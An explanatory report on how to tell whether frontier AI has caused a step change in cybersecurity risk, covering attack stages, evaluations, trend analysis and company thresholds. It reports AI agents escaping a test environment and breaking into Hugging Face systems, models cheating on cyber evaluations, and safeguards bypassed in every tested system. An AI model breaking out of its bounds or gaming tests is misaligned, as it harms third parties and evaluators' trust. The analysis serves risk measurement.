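# How to tell whether frontier AI has caused a step change in cybersecurity risk

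## Background: how AI systems are used in cyber attacks

A cyber attack is an attempt to get into a computer system without permission, take something from it, or stop it from working. Attackers have long used ordinary software to automate parts of this work. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, can now do parts that used to need a skilled person, such as reading code for flaws or working out what to try next inside a victim's network. It is hard to tell whether this has raised the risk abruptly or only continued an existing rise. The claim that "AI can hack" may mean that a model passed a test, that criminals are using it, or that more companies are losing money, and any of these can be true without the others.

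### Models, agents and scaffolds

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. On its own, it takes in text and produces text. To attack, test or repair a computer, it needs software that passes its output to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and feeds the results back. This software, called the scaffold, also holds the model's instructions and some form of memory. An agent is a model running in this loop, so that it can carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one.

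Models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. The token budget is the number of tokens a model may use on one attempt, so it limits how long an agent can keep working.

Two agents built on the same model can perform quite differently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, spent two weeks improving the scaffold of one leading model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that success on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, and that the institute's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one needed. A claim about what a model can do is therefore incomplete without the scaffold and the budget. An attacker can improve the scaffold or increase the budget long after the model's release.

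### An intrusion, stage by stage

Security teams usually break an intrusion into stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard seven-stage model called the Cyberattack Chain: reconnaissance, weaponisation (preparing the malicious code), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control (the channel over which the attacker sends orders), and actions on objectives (doing what the attacker broke in to do). The Google DeepMind team analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks and listed examples from every part of the chain.

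As an ordinary example, suppose a criminal group wants to hold a manufacturer to ransom, and the manufacturer runs a file-sharing server that anyone on the internet can reach.

The group first looks for a vulnerability, a flaw in the server's software or configuration that could let someone do what they should not be able to do. The flaw may already be listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue that gives each known flaw a numbered entry. Both the entry and the flaw are called a CVE. The software's maker normally issues a patch, or corrected version, but the flaw stays usable on every server whose owner has not installed it. beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, quoting Fortune, describes a zero-day as a flaw that the developers do not yet know about. No patch exists for it, so even owners who install every patch are exposed. AI models can help with both known and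 unknown flaws, by matching catalogue entries to the server or by reading the source code for mistakes that nobody has reported.

To use a vulnerability, attackers need an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to gain access or control. The research organisation Epoch AI distinguishes finding vulnerabilities from developing exploits in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Its example is a buffer overflow, a programming error that lets data spill into memory where it does not belong. Vulnerability discovery means spotting the faulty line, while exploit development means finding the exact input that corrupts the memory in a way that crashes the program or runs the attacker's own code. A model may be much better at one than at the other, so the number of flaws discovered is weak evidence of how many anyone could use. A working exploit is good evidence that the flaw is real,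 but a claimed exploit may not work. After the makers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online, and defenders had to check each one, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026).

Patches also help attackers, because comparing the code before and after shows where the flaw was. Google's threat analysts found an attacker's server running a system named exploit_agent that did this without supervision. It compared versions of popular web applications, looked for the repaired flaw, drafted an exploit and launched it.

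With or without an exploit, the group now has to get in, and a stolen password is often enough. In 27 confirmed cases of password-stealing malware, the security company Elastic found that attackers logged in an average of eight minutes after the infection (DQ Channels, *Elastic threat report reveals how hackers exploit trusted software*). That speed suggests automation, though not necessarily AI. Attackers do use AI models for the research behind such thefts. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) says that attackers have asked models for organisation charts of finance and human resources departments, which help them write more convincing fraudulent emails. It also describes what Google's analysts believe was the first zero-day exploit that an attacker developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second step of a two-step login, so an attacker still needed a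 valid username and password to use it.

The first machine an intruder reaches rarely holds what the intruder wants. The intruder has to move from one machine to the next (lateral movement) and acquire an administrator's rights along the way (privilege escalation). This takes a long series of steps, each depending on earlier ones, and AI systems used to be bad at it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, lists failures that include issuing irrelevant commands, losing track of the state of the operation, and not recovering from simple errors. Evaluators test for this in a cyber range, a simulated network where a multi-step attack can do no damage. One such range has nine stages. The models that the UK AI Security Institute had tested on it by October 2025 increasingly completed the easiest of the first three stages, but seldom the other two.

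That account is now out of date. By November 2026, Dekel and Fakterman had tracked campaigns in which attackers used autonomous agents to automate intrusions across several platforms (*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, 2026). The agents relied on standard tools and left recognisable traces. Google's analysts also saw agents carry out whole stages of live intrusions, exploiting simple vulnerabilities and changing tactics in response to the target's output. The analysts said these systems give up stealth to gain speed.

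In the final stage, theft or disruption, the group copies the manufacturer's files, encrypts the originals and demands payment. Rodriguez and colleagues list attackers using AI to find sensitive documents in large data stores and to automate the theft of data from hijacked email accounts. *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a real case from the second quarter of 2026. An attacker who had broken into one organisation's cloud systems used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other parties' credentials in under six hours. The agents ran the scanning, fixed their own errors and switched network addresses without manual help.

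The amount of human work an intrusion requires is changing. According to the February safety report, no end-to-end AI attack was known in the real world, although one AI developer had reported an intrusion in which its models did 80–90% of the work. In September, Google's analysts had still not seen a fully autonomous pipeline used against real targets. Two months later, they reported automated discovery and exploitation "without a human in the loop for the first time". Their evidence was exploit_agent, a single server described as a pilot in a comment in its configuration. It covers the first half of an attack, and someone still had to build it and start it.

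At every stage, AI can help an attacker in two ways, which Rodriguez and colleagues call capability uplift and throughput uplift. Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. Capability uplift lets people mount attacks that were beyond their skill, and throughput uplift lets them mount more attacks, faster. Reports from late 2026 describe both. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026), the FBI warned that ARTEX, an open-source platform for running attack agents, enables people "with minimal technical expertise" to conduct complex operations against many targets at once. Whitehouse (2026), writing in *CTO at NCSC Summary* as technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, described that November's activity as low in sophistication but high in volume and pace. The two accounts are consistent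 if the novices are running simple attacks in bulk. The two kinds of uplift would lead to different kinds of damage, though, and a defender who patches promptly has much less to fear from bulk attacks.

### From capability to harm

A model that can carry out an intrusion causes harm only if attackers get access to it and use it against a target, the attack succeeds, and the victim suffers a loss. Different evidence is relevant to each of these steps.

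| Link | What one needs to know | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the model do the task, given a good scaffold and enough tokens? | Evaluations, including cyber ranges; red-team exercises |
| Access | Can attackers get the model, at a price they can pay and without its safeguards? | Tests of safeguards; prices and release terms; thefts of accounts |
| Attempted attacks | Are attackers using it on real targets? | AI developers' records of misuse; observation of attackers and their servers |
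| Successful attacks | How many attempts get through? | Incident records from victims, responders and authorities |
| Harm | What do the intrusions cost? | Loss data: money stolen, ransoms, repair costs, lost service |

In a red-team exercise, specialists attack a system with its owner's consent. An exercise on a real system is a harder test than a simulation, but success still shows only that skilled people with permission could carry out the attack. The UK institute similarly cautions that its own evaluations do not capture everything that determines a capability's effect in the world.

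Limits on access to AI models can keep a capability from attackers for months. In September 2026 Google's analysts named the cost of the best models and of computing power among the main barriers for attackers. Some attackers avoid this cost by breaking into a company's cloud account and using AI models at the company's expense. Help Net Security put the resulting bills at $1 million in the worst cases. Underground shops resell such access by the token. Safeguards are another barrier, but the UK AI Security Institute found a way past them in every system it had tested, though the effort required varied widely. Developers cannot withdraw access to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, or enforce safeguards on them. In late 2025 the institute estimated that these models were four to eight months behind closed ones.

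ARTEX is a free scaffold, and the FBI says attackers were using it by August 2026. The release of a good scaffold might therefore increase attacks, even without a new model.

Attempted attacks can increase without a matching increase in successful ones, because defenders also have AI and can find and patch a flaw before anyone exploits it. A rise in recorded incidents may come from better detection, and even a real rise may have causes other than AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an 87% rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations in a year, but describes AI's contribution to the trend in data and credential theft as limited and probably secondary to other factors.

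Incident counts are also a poor guide to harm, because one theft can cause more harm than thousands of minor break-ins. Hackers took US$6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on a single day in October 2026, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). A loss total that includes this theft measures harm well enough, but it cannot show whether attacks in general became more common or more damaging.

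### Misuse and unauthorised agent action

The chain as described starts with a person who wants the attack to happen, which makes it misuse. Agents can also break into systems that nobody told them to enter. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the company's experimental agents got out of their test environment in July 2026 and into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, an AI development platform.

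Misuse differs from unauthorised agent action in that a person authorised the agent to attack that target. The degree of automation doesn't matter, so an attacker who leaves exploit_agent running overnight is misusing AI even though nobody is at the keyboard. The July break-in was unauthorised agent action because the people who started the test had not authorised the agent to attack that target.

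Prices, account bans and refusals make it harder for criminals to use capable models. These parts of the chain don't apply to a developer's own agents, which may also run on models that the public cannot yet use, so an incident involving them can happen before a model is released. Such an incident is evidence about the model's capability and the developer's controls, but not about how many criminals have the same tools. Including it in a count of criminal attacks would make both the incident and the count harder to interpret.

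Some incidents involve AI in a third way, as the target. A suspected North Korean group altered settings files in its victims' code repositories so that starting Claude Code, a coding assistant, would download a backdoor (a hidden way to regain access). An incident record might well label this "AI-related", but the attackers used the assistant to deliver the backdoor, and the label would not show that AI had made them more capable.

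### The events of 2026

Three developments in 2026 made this a pressing question. In spring, evaluators found that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was well ahead of the earlier trend, at least in developing exploits. In July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face. In October, most of the 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms that Reuters surveyed reported a sharp rise in breaches, and some turned victims away for lack of staff. This sequence does not establish cause and effect. The spring results concern capability, the October reports concern successful attacks, and neither examines the steps in between, which are access and attempts. In addition, no criminal was directing the agents in the July break-in.

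## Stating what would count as a step change

The claim that AI has caused a step change in cyber risk is too vague to test unless it states what jumped, compared with what, and which result would show that it hadn't. Without those details, supporters can count a rise in intrusions as confirmation and respond to a fall by saying that attacks now do more damage or that the increase is still coming.

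### Making the claim testable

Anyone who claims a step change has to name the quantity that changed, such as the number of intrusions that a fixed group of incident response firms confirms. "Risk" is too broad, because it covers everything from capability to harm. The claim also needs a unit of time and a baseline period whose trend shows what would probably have happened anyway. The person making the claim has to say in advance which result would refute it.

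Suppose a new AI model becomes available to attackers at the end of April. A testable claim would be that in every month from May to August, ten named firms will confirm at least 20% more intrusions than their January-to-April trend predicts. A single month below that line refutes it. (Four months is far too short a baseline for real data, but it keeps the arithmetic easy.)

### Four patterns

The invented series below show four things that could happen to the firms' monthly count. They are identical until April.

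| Pattern | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 |
| Slope change | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 150 | 170 | 190 | 210 |
| Level shift | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 180 | 190 | 200 | 210 |
| Temporary spike | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 180 | 150 | 160 | 170 |

A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of growth, here from 10 extra intrusions a month to 20. A level shift is a sudden rise above the earlier trend, after which growth may continue at the old rate. A temporary spike is a sudden rise followed by a return to the old trend. Real data may combine these, as when a sudden rise is followed by faster growth.

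Only the level shift satisfies the claim about the ten firms, because the slope change stays below the 20% line (168, 180, 192 and 204) until August. In everyday speech, people might call either pattern a step change, which is a good reason to say which one is meant.

A before-and-after comparison can't identify a step change here, because the average for May to August is 35% higher than the average for January to April even if the old trend continues. One month of data isn't enough either. The level shift and the temporary spike both reach 180 intrusions in May, and they can't be told apart until June. The unit of time also matters, since the spike's 40 extra intrusions put May 29% above the trend but the April-to-June quarter less than 10% above it.

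The patterns come from a method that medical researchers use to judge the effects of new laws and treatments. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016) explains it with Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Researchers studying the ban expected an immediate level change in hospital admissions for acute heart problems, because earlier evidence suggested the acute effects of smoke fade quickly. After the ban, admissions were about 11% below the trend.

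Lopez Bernal and colleagues insist on choosing the expected pattern before looking at the outcome. Trying several patterns on the finished data makes it more likely that one will fit by chance. For AI and hacking, the choice depends on how we expect attackers to use the new capability. If a free scaffold lets thousands of novices start at once, we would expect a level shift. If criminal groups adopt the capability one after another, the result would look more like a slope change. A race to exploit a batch of newly published flaws before owners install the patches should produce a spike. Any of these patterns might start after a delay.

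For a quantity that grows by doubling, the old trend is the doubling time. A series that runs 100, 200, 400, 800 has a constant growth rate, even though its last step adds more than the earlier steps combined and it rises steeply on a chart with a linear scale.

A capability claim from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) comes close to this standard. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures the length of cyber task that models complete 80% of the time, with a baseline starting in late 2024. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Two later models were well above that trend. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated break or part of a faster trend, so the data fitted both a level shift and a slope change.

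### How large a jump has to be

The 20% in the example was arbitrary. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measures a jump by how many years early the new result arrived, a scale that works for very different technologies.

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. An invention now takes it to 800. That gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. It calls a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departs from it, which is a matter of judgement.

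*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found that large, robust jumps were rare. Across 38 trends there were 14, which came from only ten events and made up about 1.4% of new data points. The trends were chosen because they looked likely to contain jumps, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive power for a given weight. Neither of the two AI trends had a comparable jump. AlexNet, an image-recognition system, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend, and the ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly that Grace called a point four years ahead of the trend "eye-catching".

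Whether a development counts as a step change depends heavily on the trend it is compared with. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship sizes to grow steadily or exponentially. But British warship sizes had been growing faster than exponentially, and against that trend the ship was only 11 or 13 years early. Anyone who claims a step change therefore has to state the shape of the expected trend and the period it covers.

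Grace also noticed that jumps tend to accompany changes in the growth rate. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at least once, and in fourteen of those, at least one such change coincided with a jump. She describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds for hacking, a jump would be a reason to check whether the growth rate has changed too.

The method suits AI, but years of progress are the wrong unit. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, ten years of progress is more than 25 doublings, or a factor of nearly 50 million. A model that could handle 16-minute tasks would have to be followed directly by one that could handle tasks of more than a thousand years. No plausible model could count as even a moderate discontinuity, however much trouble it caused.

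Months of earlier progress are a more informative unit. In the invented level shift, the count reached 180 in May, and the old trend would have reached it in September, so the jump is four months. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside estimate that Claude Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development. That would not be a discontinuity by AI Impacts' thresholds, but it would still matter to a company that had planned to spend those seven months replacing its old servers. However, noise can easily put a result a few months ahead of a trend, so a clear baseline is even more important with this smaller unit.

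### How smooth progress can produce abrupt success

Outcomes can change abruptly even when the technology improves gradually. Until 1919, ships were the fastest way across the Atlantic. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but none could fly far enough to make the crossing. When their range reached the necessary 1,600 miles or so, the record speed for the crossing rose about fourfold at once. Grace argues that incremental improvements in speed and range can explain the jump. The same could happen with hacking tools if they improved for years while they were too expensive for most criminals, and then became affordable.

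Success can also come suddenly when an attack has many steps. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as in one of AISI's simulated corporate networks, and every step must succeed. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability p³².

| Success per step | Full success, 5 steps | Full success, 32 steps | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
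| 90% | 59.0% | 3.4% | 8.7 |
| 95% | 77.4% | 19.4% | 15.3 |
| 98% | 90.4% | 52.4% | 23.3 |
| 99% | 95.1% | 72.5% | 27.2 |

When an agent's success rate on each step improves from 90% to 98%, its chance of finishing the long attack rises from about one in 30 to better than even, though someone who watches it do one task might not notice much difference. The same improvement raises its chance of finishing the five-step attack much less. The number of steps completed before the first failure, shown in the last column, rises far more gradually than the rate of full success.

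These figures are an illustration, because real attacks violate the assumptions in several ways. Anterola and colleagues use a more general version, in which each stage has its own probability of success given that all earlier stages succeeded. Multiplying those probabilities is always valid, but it is risky to use the same number for every stage regardless of what happened before.

Retries make the biggest difference. If an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, an independent second try raises that to 99%, because both tries would have to fail. Its chance of completing the attack rises from 3.4% to 72.5% without any improvement in the model. Alternative routes have a similar effect. If a fraudulent email and a software flaw each offer an independent 50% chance of getting in, an attacker who can try both has a 75% chance. But on a defended network, a failed try may set off an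 alarm and end the attack.

Failures also tend to come together. If an agent does everything right in nine runs out of ten and everything wrong in the tenth, it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, but it completes the attack in 90% of runs rather than the 3.4% the formula gives. A single hard step has the opposite effect. With 31 steps that never fail and one that succeeds 20% of the time, the average per step is 97.5%, so the formula gives full success in about 44% of runs, when the true figure is 20%. In that case, a breakthrough on the hard step could take the agent from occasional to certain success, and that jump would be a real change in capability.

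### The dispute over scoring

AI researchers have already argued at length about sudden jumps in capability. Some abilities, which they called "emergent", seemed absent from small models and then appeared abruptly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

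"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested models from the GPT-3 family on arithmetic, such as adding two four-digit numbers. When only a completely correct answer earned credit, the ability seemed to appear suddenly at a certain model size. Performance improved smoothly with size when the same answers were scored by how many tokens needed correcting. In a large public collection of tests, more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. To show that the effect was general, the paper also produced artificial jumps in image-recognition models by switching to all-or-nothing scores.

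Their other explanation was that researchers had asked too few questions. When given more, small models that had seemed to fail completely occasionally succeeded. The problem is worse for simulated attacks, which evaluators may run only ten times per model. An agent with a true success rate of 3.4% will fail all ten attempts about 70% of the time. Anterola and colleagues calculate that an agent that completes two of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. In the simplified calculation, that range is compatible with both 90% and 98% success per step.

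Anterola and colleagues regard the first full completions of AISI's 32-step attack as a change of regime, because no model from before 2026 had completed it. A first full completion is a reasonable warning threshold, but it is weaker as evidence of a jump in capability, because two successive models had averaged 11 and then 16 steps without either ever completing the attack.

Defenders of emergent abilities replied that the all-or-nothing score is often the right one. Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, points out that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and has no use for partial credit for 37. The argument is even stronger for an attacker. A ransomware group that gets through 31 steps and fails at the encryption has nothing to unlock in return for payment. (It may still have stolen passwords to sell, so the outcome isn't always quite all or nothing.)

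Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) uses the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. With training, the athlete's jumps get steadily higher while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply, and both measurements are correct. The post adds that people often don't know how to divide a complex task into simpler, predictable parts before a model has solved it, so smooth underlying progress may not give much warning.

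Later work found some jumps that remain when the scoring changes, and Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed that every jump was an illusion. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined models at different points in their training, using two measures that give partial credit on multiple-choice tests. Performance still rose sharply once the models' error in predicting text fell below a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models on addition from different random starting points, and the results still fell into separate clusters under a continuous measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review from November, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all.

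Statistical cut-offs for a jump can also miss obvious cases. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of four successively larger models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Under the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used, this series falls below their cut-off for emergence, even though most people would call the last result a jump.

For cyber attacks, it makes sense to report both the rate of full success and a measure that gives partial credit, such as the average number of steps completed. If only full success jumps, the model's underlying skill has probably been improving steadily, though attackers may suddenly achieve much more. If both jump, all-or-nothing scoring can't fully explain the change. In either case, more attacks may succeed, and network defenders need to prepare.

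### Why a declared threshold is not a step in capability

AI companies set their own warning thresholds, and news that a model has crossed one can sound like news of a step change. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, has two levels for cybersecurity. A model reaches "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to larger-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches the higher level, "Critical", if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish given only a broad goal.

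OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, as a precaution, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. Its systems before Astra had been High rather than Critical (Tarre, *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, 2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 18 August it had "preliminary evidence" that the model might meet the threshold (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026), and on 1 September it confirmed that Astra met it (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

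OpenAI attributed the confirmation to additional evidence and evaluations. The dates therefore reflect the company's growing confidence and don't show when the capability appeared.

The move from High to Critical in seven months also doesn't show how fast capability was growing. If a score rose by 5 points every month, with High at 50 and Critical at 85, models would cross the two lines seven months apart even though the trend was perfectly straight. OpenAI's real levels are verbal descriptions with no measured distance between them, so a model labeled High may only just qualify or may be close to Critical.

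Other companies would have labelled the same capability differently. Anterola and colleagues compared the published policies and found that Google DeepMind's single cyber threshold depends on how much additional harm a model could cause, while OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do. Anthropic's current policy has no cyber threshold. An Anthropic model as capable as Astra could therefore appear without any such declaration, so the number of declarations is a poor measure of how often capability has jumped.

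Declaring a step change can also reduce risk, because it may lead a company to restrict access. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to restrict who could use those tools, and that its safeguards could interrupt even legitimate work.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September, also called Astra "a significant step up in cyber capabilities". Unlike the label, this is a claim about the size of the change from earlier models, and it may well be true. Testing it requires a quantity that evaluators measured in the same way for Astra and for those models.

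## Measuring capability against its earlier trend

Evaluators can test whether a new AI model has broken from the earlier trend by giving it the same tasks as its predecessors and working out how long models would have taken to reach its score at the old rate of progress. For hacking, they often express the score as a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The research non-profit METR has used this method for software engineering, and other evaluators, including AISI, have applied it to cyber tasks.

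### From task scores to months ahead

Evaluators first need tasks of very different lengths and an idea of how long each would take a human expert, preferably from timing experts at work. Each model then attempts the tasks, usually several times. Models tend to succeed at the shortest tasks and fail at the longest, so evaluators fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = a − b × log₂(human time in minutes)

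The values of a and b are the ones that best match a particular model's results. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the time, going from 1 minute to 2 makes a task harder by as much as going from 4 hours to 8. An invented model with a = 6 and b = 1 would do this well:

| Human time | 1 min | 4 min | 16 min | 64 min | 256 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 99.8% | 98.2% | 88.1% | 50% | 11.9% |

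Its 50% horizon is 64 minutes. The horizon at any other probability p is

H = 2^((a − ln(p / (1 − p))) / b)

which gives an 80% horizon of about 25 minutes. A second model with a = 3 and b = 0.5 has the same 50% horizon, but its success rate falls off more gradually with length, and its 80% horizon is only about 9 minutes. It is therefore a mistake to set a 50% horizon from one study against an 80% horizon from another.

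Next, evaluators plot the horizons of the leading models, meaning those that were the best available when they came out, against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale, steady doubling makes a straight line, and the slope gives the doubling time. Extending the line to the new model's release date gives a predicted horizon for it, and the departure from the trend is

months ahead = doubling time × log₂(observed horizon / predicted horizon)

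Suppose the trend predicts a horizon of 60 minutes, the new model reaches 180 minutes, and the doubling time is 4.7 months. The observed horizon is three times the prediction, which is log₂(3), or about 1.58, doublings. The model is therefore about 1.58 × 4.7 ≈ 7.4 months ahead of the trend.

The choice of baseline affects this answer in two ways. A slower trend predicts a shorter horizon for the new model, and it also takes longer to close any given gap. Suppose the leading model 9.4 months earlier had a horizon of 15 minutes, exactly on the trend. The table shows what different doubling times would then imply for the new model's 180-minute horizon.

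| Doubling time of the earlier trend | Predicted horizon | New model's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 months | 73 min | 5.3 months |
| 4.7 months | 60 min | 7.4 months |
| 5.0 months | 55 min | 8.5 months |
| 8.0 months | 34 min | 19.3 months |

We also have to leave the new model out of the fit. If we drew the line from the old model's 15 minutes to the new one's 180, the doubling time would be 2.6 months and the new model would have no lead over the trend.

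### AISI's doubling times

The doubling times in that table come from AISI, which measures models on its narrow cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks. In each task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness, for instance in a website or in a program it must first reverse-engineer. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It reports each model's 80% horizon and, to compare old and new models on equal terms, gives each one a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

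In November 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of tasks AI models could complete, measured by the time a human would need, was doubling every 8 months at both 50% and 80% reliability. AISI published the 50% version in its trends report, where this length rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The human times in that version were all expert estimates. AISI called 8 months an upper bound on the doubling time, so the real growth may have been faster. The February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months covers only the period since late 2024, when "reasoning" models (which work through a problem in writing before they answer) appeared.

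AISI describes the change from 8 months to 4.7 as an acceleration. The later estimate starts from a later date, which alone can make a difference of this size, so the change doesn't show that growth sped up between November and February. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research organisation, fitted two trends to its own cyber results and got 9.8 months for models released since 2019 but 5.7 for those released since 2024. The ratio is almost the same as AISI's. Growth does seem to have sped up, but the faster period began well over a year before Mythos Preview.

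AISI also checked whether its 4.7-month estimate depended on any one model. When it left out one model at a time, the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In the invented example, that range changes the lead by about three months but doesn't remove it. The check can't detect errors that affect every model, such as an unrepresentative choice of tasks.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then far above both the 8-month and 4.7-month trends. AISI called this a "step-change" but reasonably left open whether the break was isolated. Both models came out in April 2026, so AISI had no later model to show whether growth would continue at the old rate from the new level.

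For comparison, AISI used METR's results to estimate that the 80% horizon for software engineering tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. Adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only to 4.0 months, which is weak evidence that the model stood out less in general programming than in hacking.

### When the test runs out

AISI could not say how far above the trend Mythos Preview was because AISI's test suite was close to saturation, meaning that models score too near the maximum for a test to distinguish between them. Only six tasks in the suite take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the token cap. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed the cap.

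A logistic curve can show where success begins to fall only if the model fails some tasks. If a model never fails, moving the curve towards longer tasks always improves the fit, so there is no best estimate of the horizon. AISI calculated its margins of error by randomly resampling the tasks and runs 1,000 times. The upper margins were very large for the two new models.

The lower end is also less certain than a perfect score suggests, because six tasks are a small sample, however often a model repeats them. A model that could solve 80% of all possible cyber tasks of this length, and always failed the rest, would still have about a one in four chance of solving all six that AISI happened to choose. A model that could solve only 60% would have about a one in twenty chance. The tasks' lengths are uncertain too, because AISI has timed few humans on them.

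Scores can also mislead because models sometimes cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A solved task is evidence of hacking skill only if the model solved it as intended, or at least in a way that would work against a real target.

### The effect of the token budget

Without the 2.5-million-token cap, success rates on AISI's test are so high that horizons become impossible to calculate. But the cap also makes the test understate what models can do, because longer tasks require more tokens and are cut off first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved around 8% of the tasks in the suite only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some needed up to 50 million.

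Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened one recent model's time horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. AISI's estimate for the current frontier rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour estimate is rough because the longest task AISI described in May takes 12 hours.

A sevenfold rise is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 4.7 months. An evaluator who tested the old models with a small budget and the new one with a large budget could therefore report a year's jump that came only from the change in budget. AISI's comparison avoids this because it used the same cap for every model.

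The measured rate of progress depends on the token budget as well. Newer models make better use of extra tokens, so for models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time were 4.7 months at the lower budget, it would be about 2.9 months at the higher one. Neither is the true rate, because attackers have different budgets. The slower rate may be closer for a criminal who pays for every token, and the faster rate for a well-funded group.

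These trends also average over uneven progress across tasks. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

### Lyptus Research's horizons

Lyptus Research's study gives a second set of cyber horizons. It used seven existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and a new set of 291 tasks, with time estimates that ten offensive security professionals helped to calibrate. At 50% reliability, the horizon was 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The day before Anthropic released Mythos Preview to its partners, Clark wrote that both models were above both of Lyptus's trend lines.

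If the leading models of early 2026 were already pulling ahead of the trend, part of Mythos Preview's lead may come from an acceleration that began before it. But the token budget also made a large difference here. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when it had ten million tokens rather than two million. That gain, from the same model, equals ten months of progress at Lyptus's recent doubling time.

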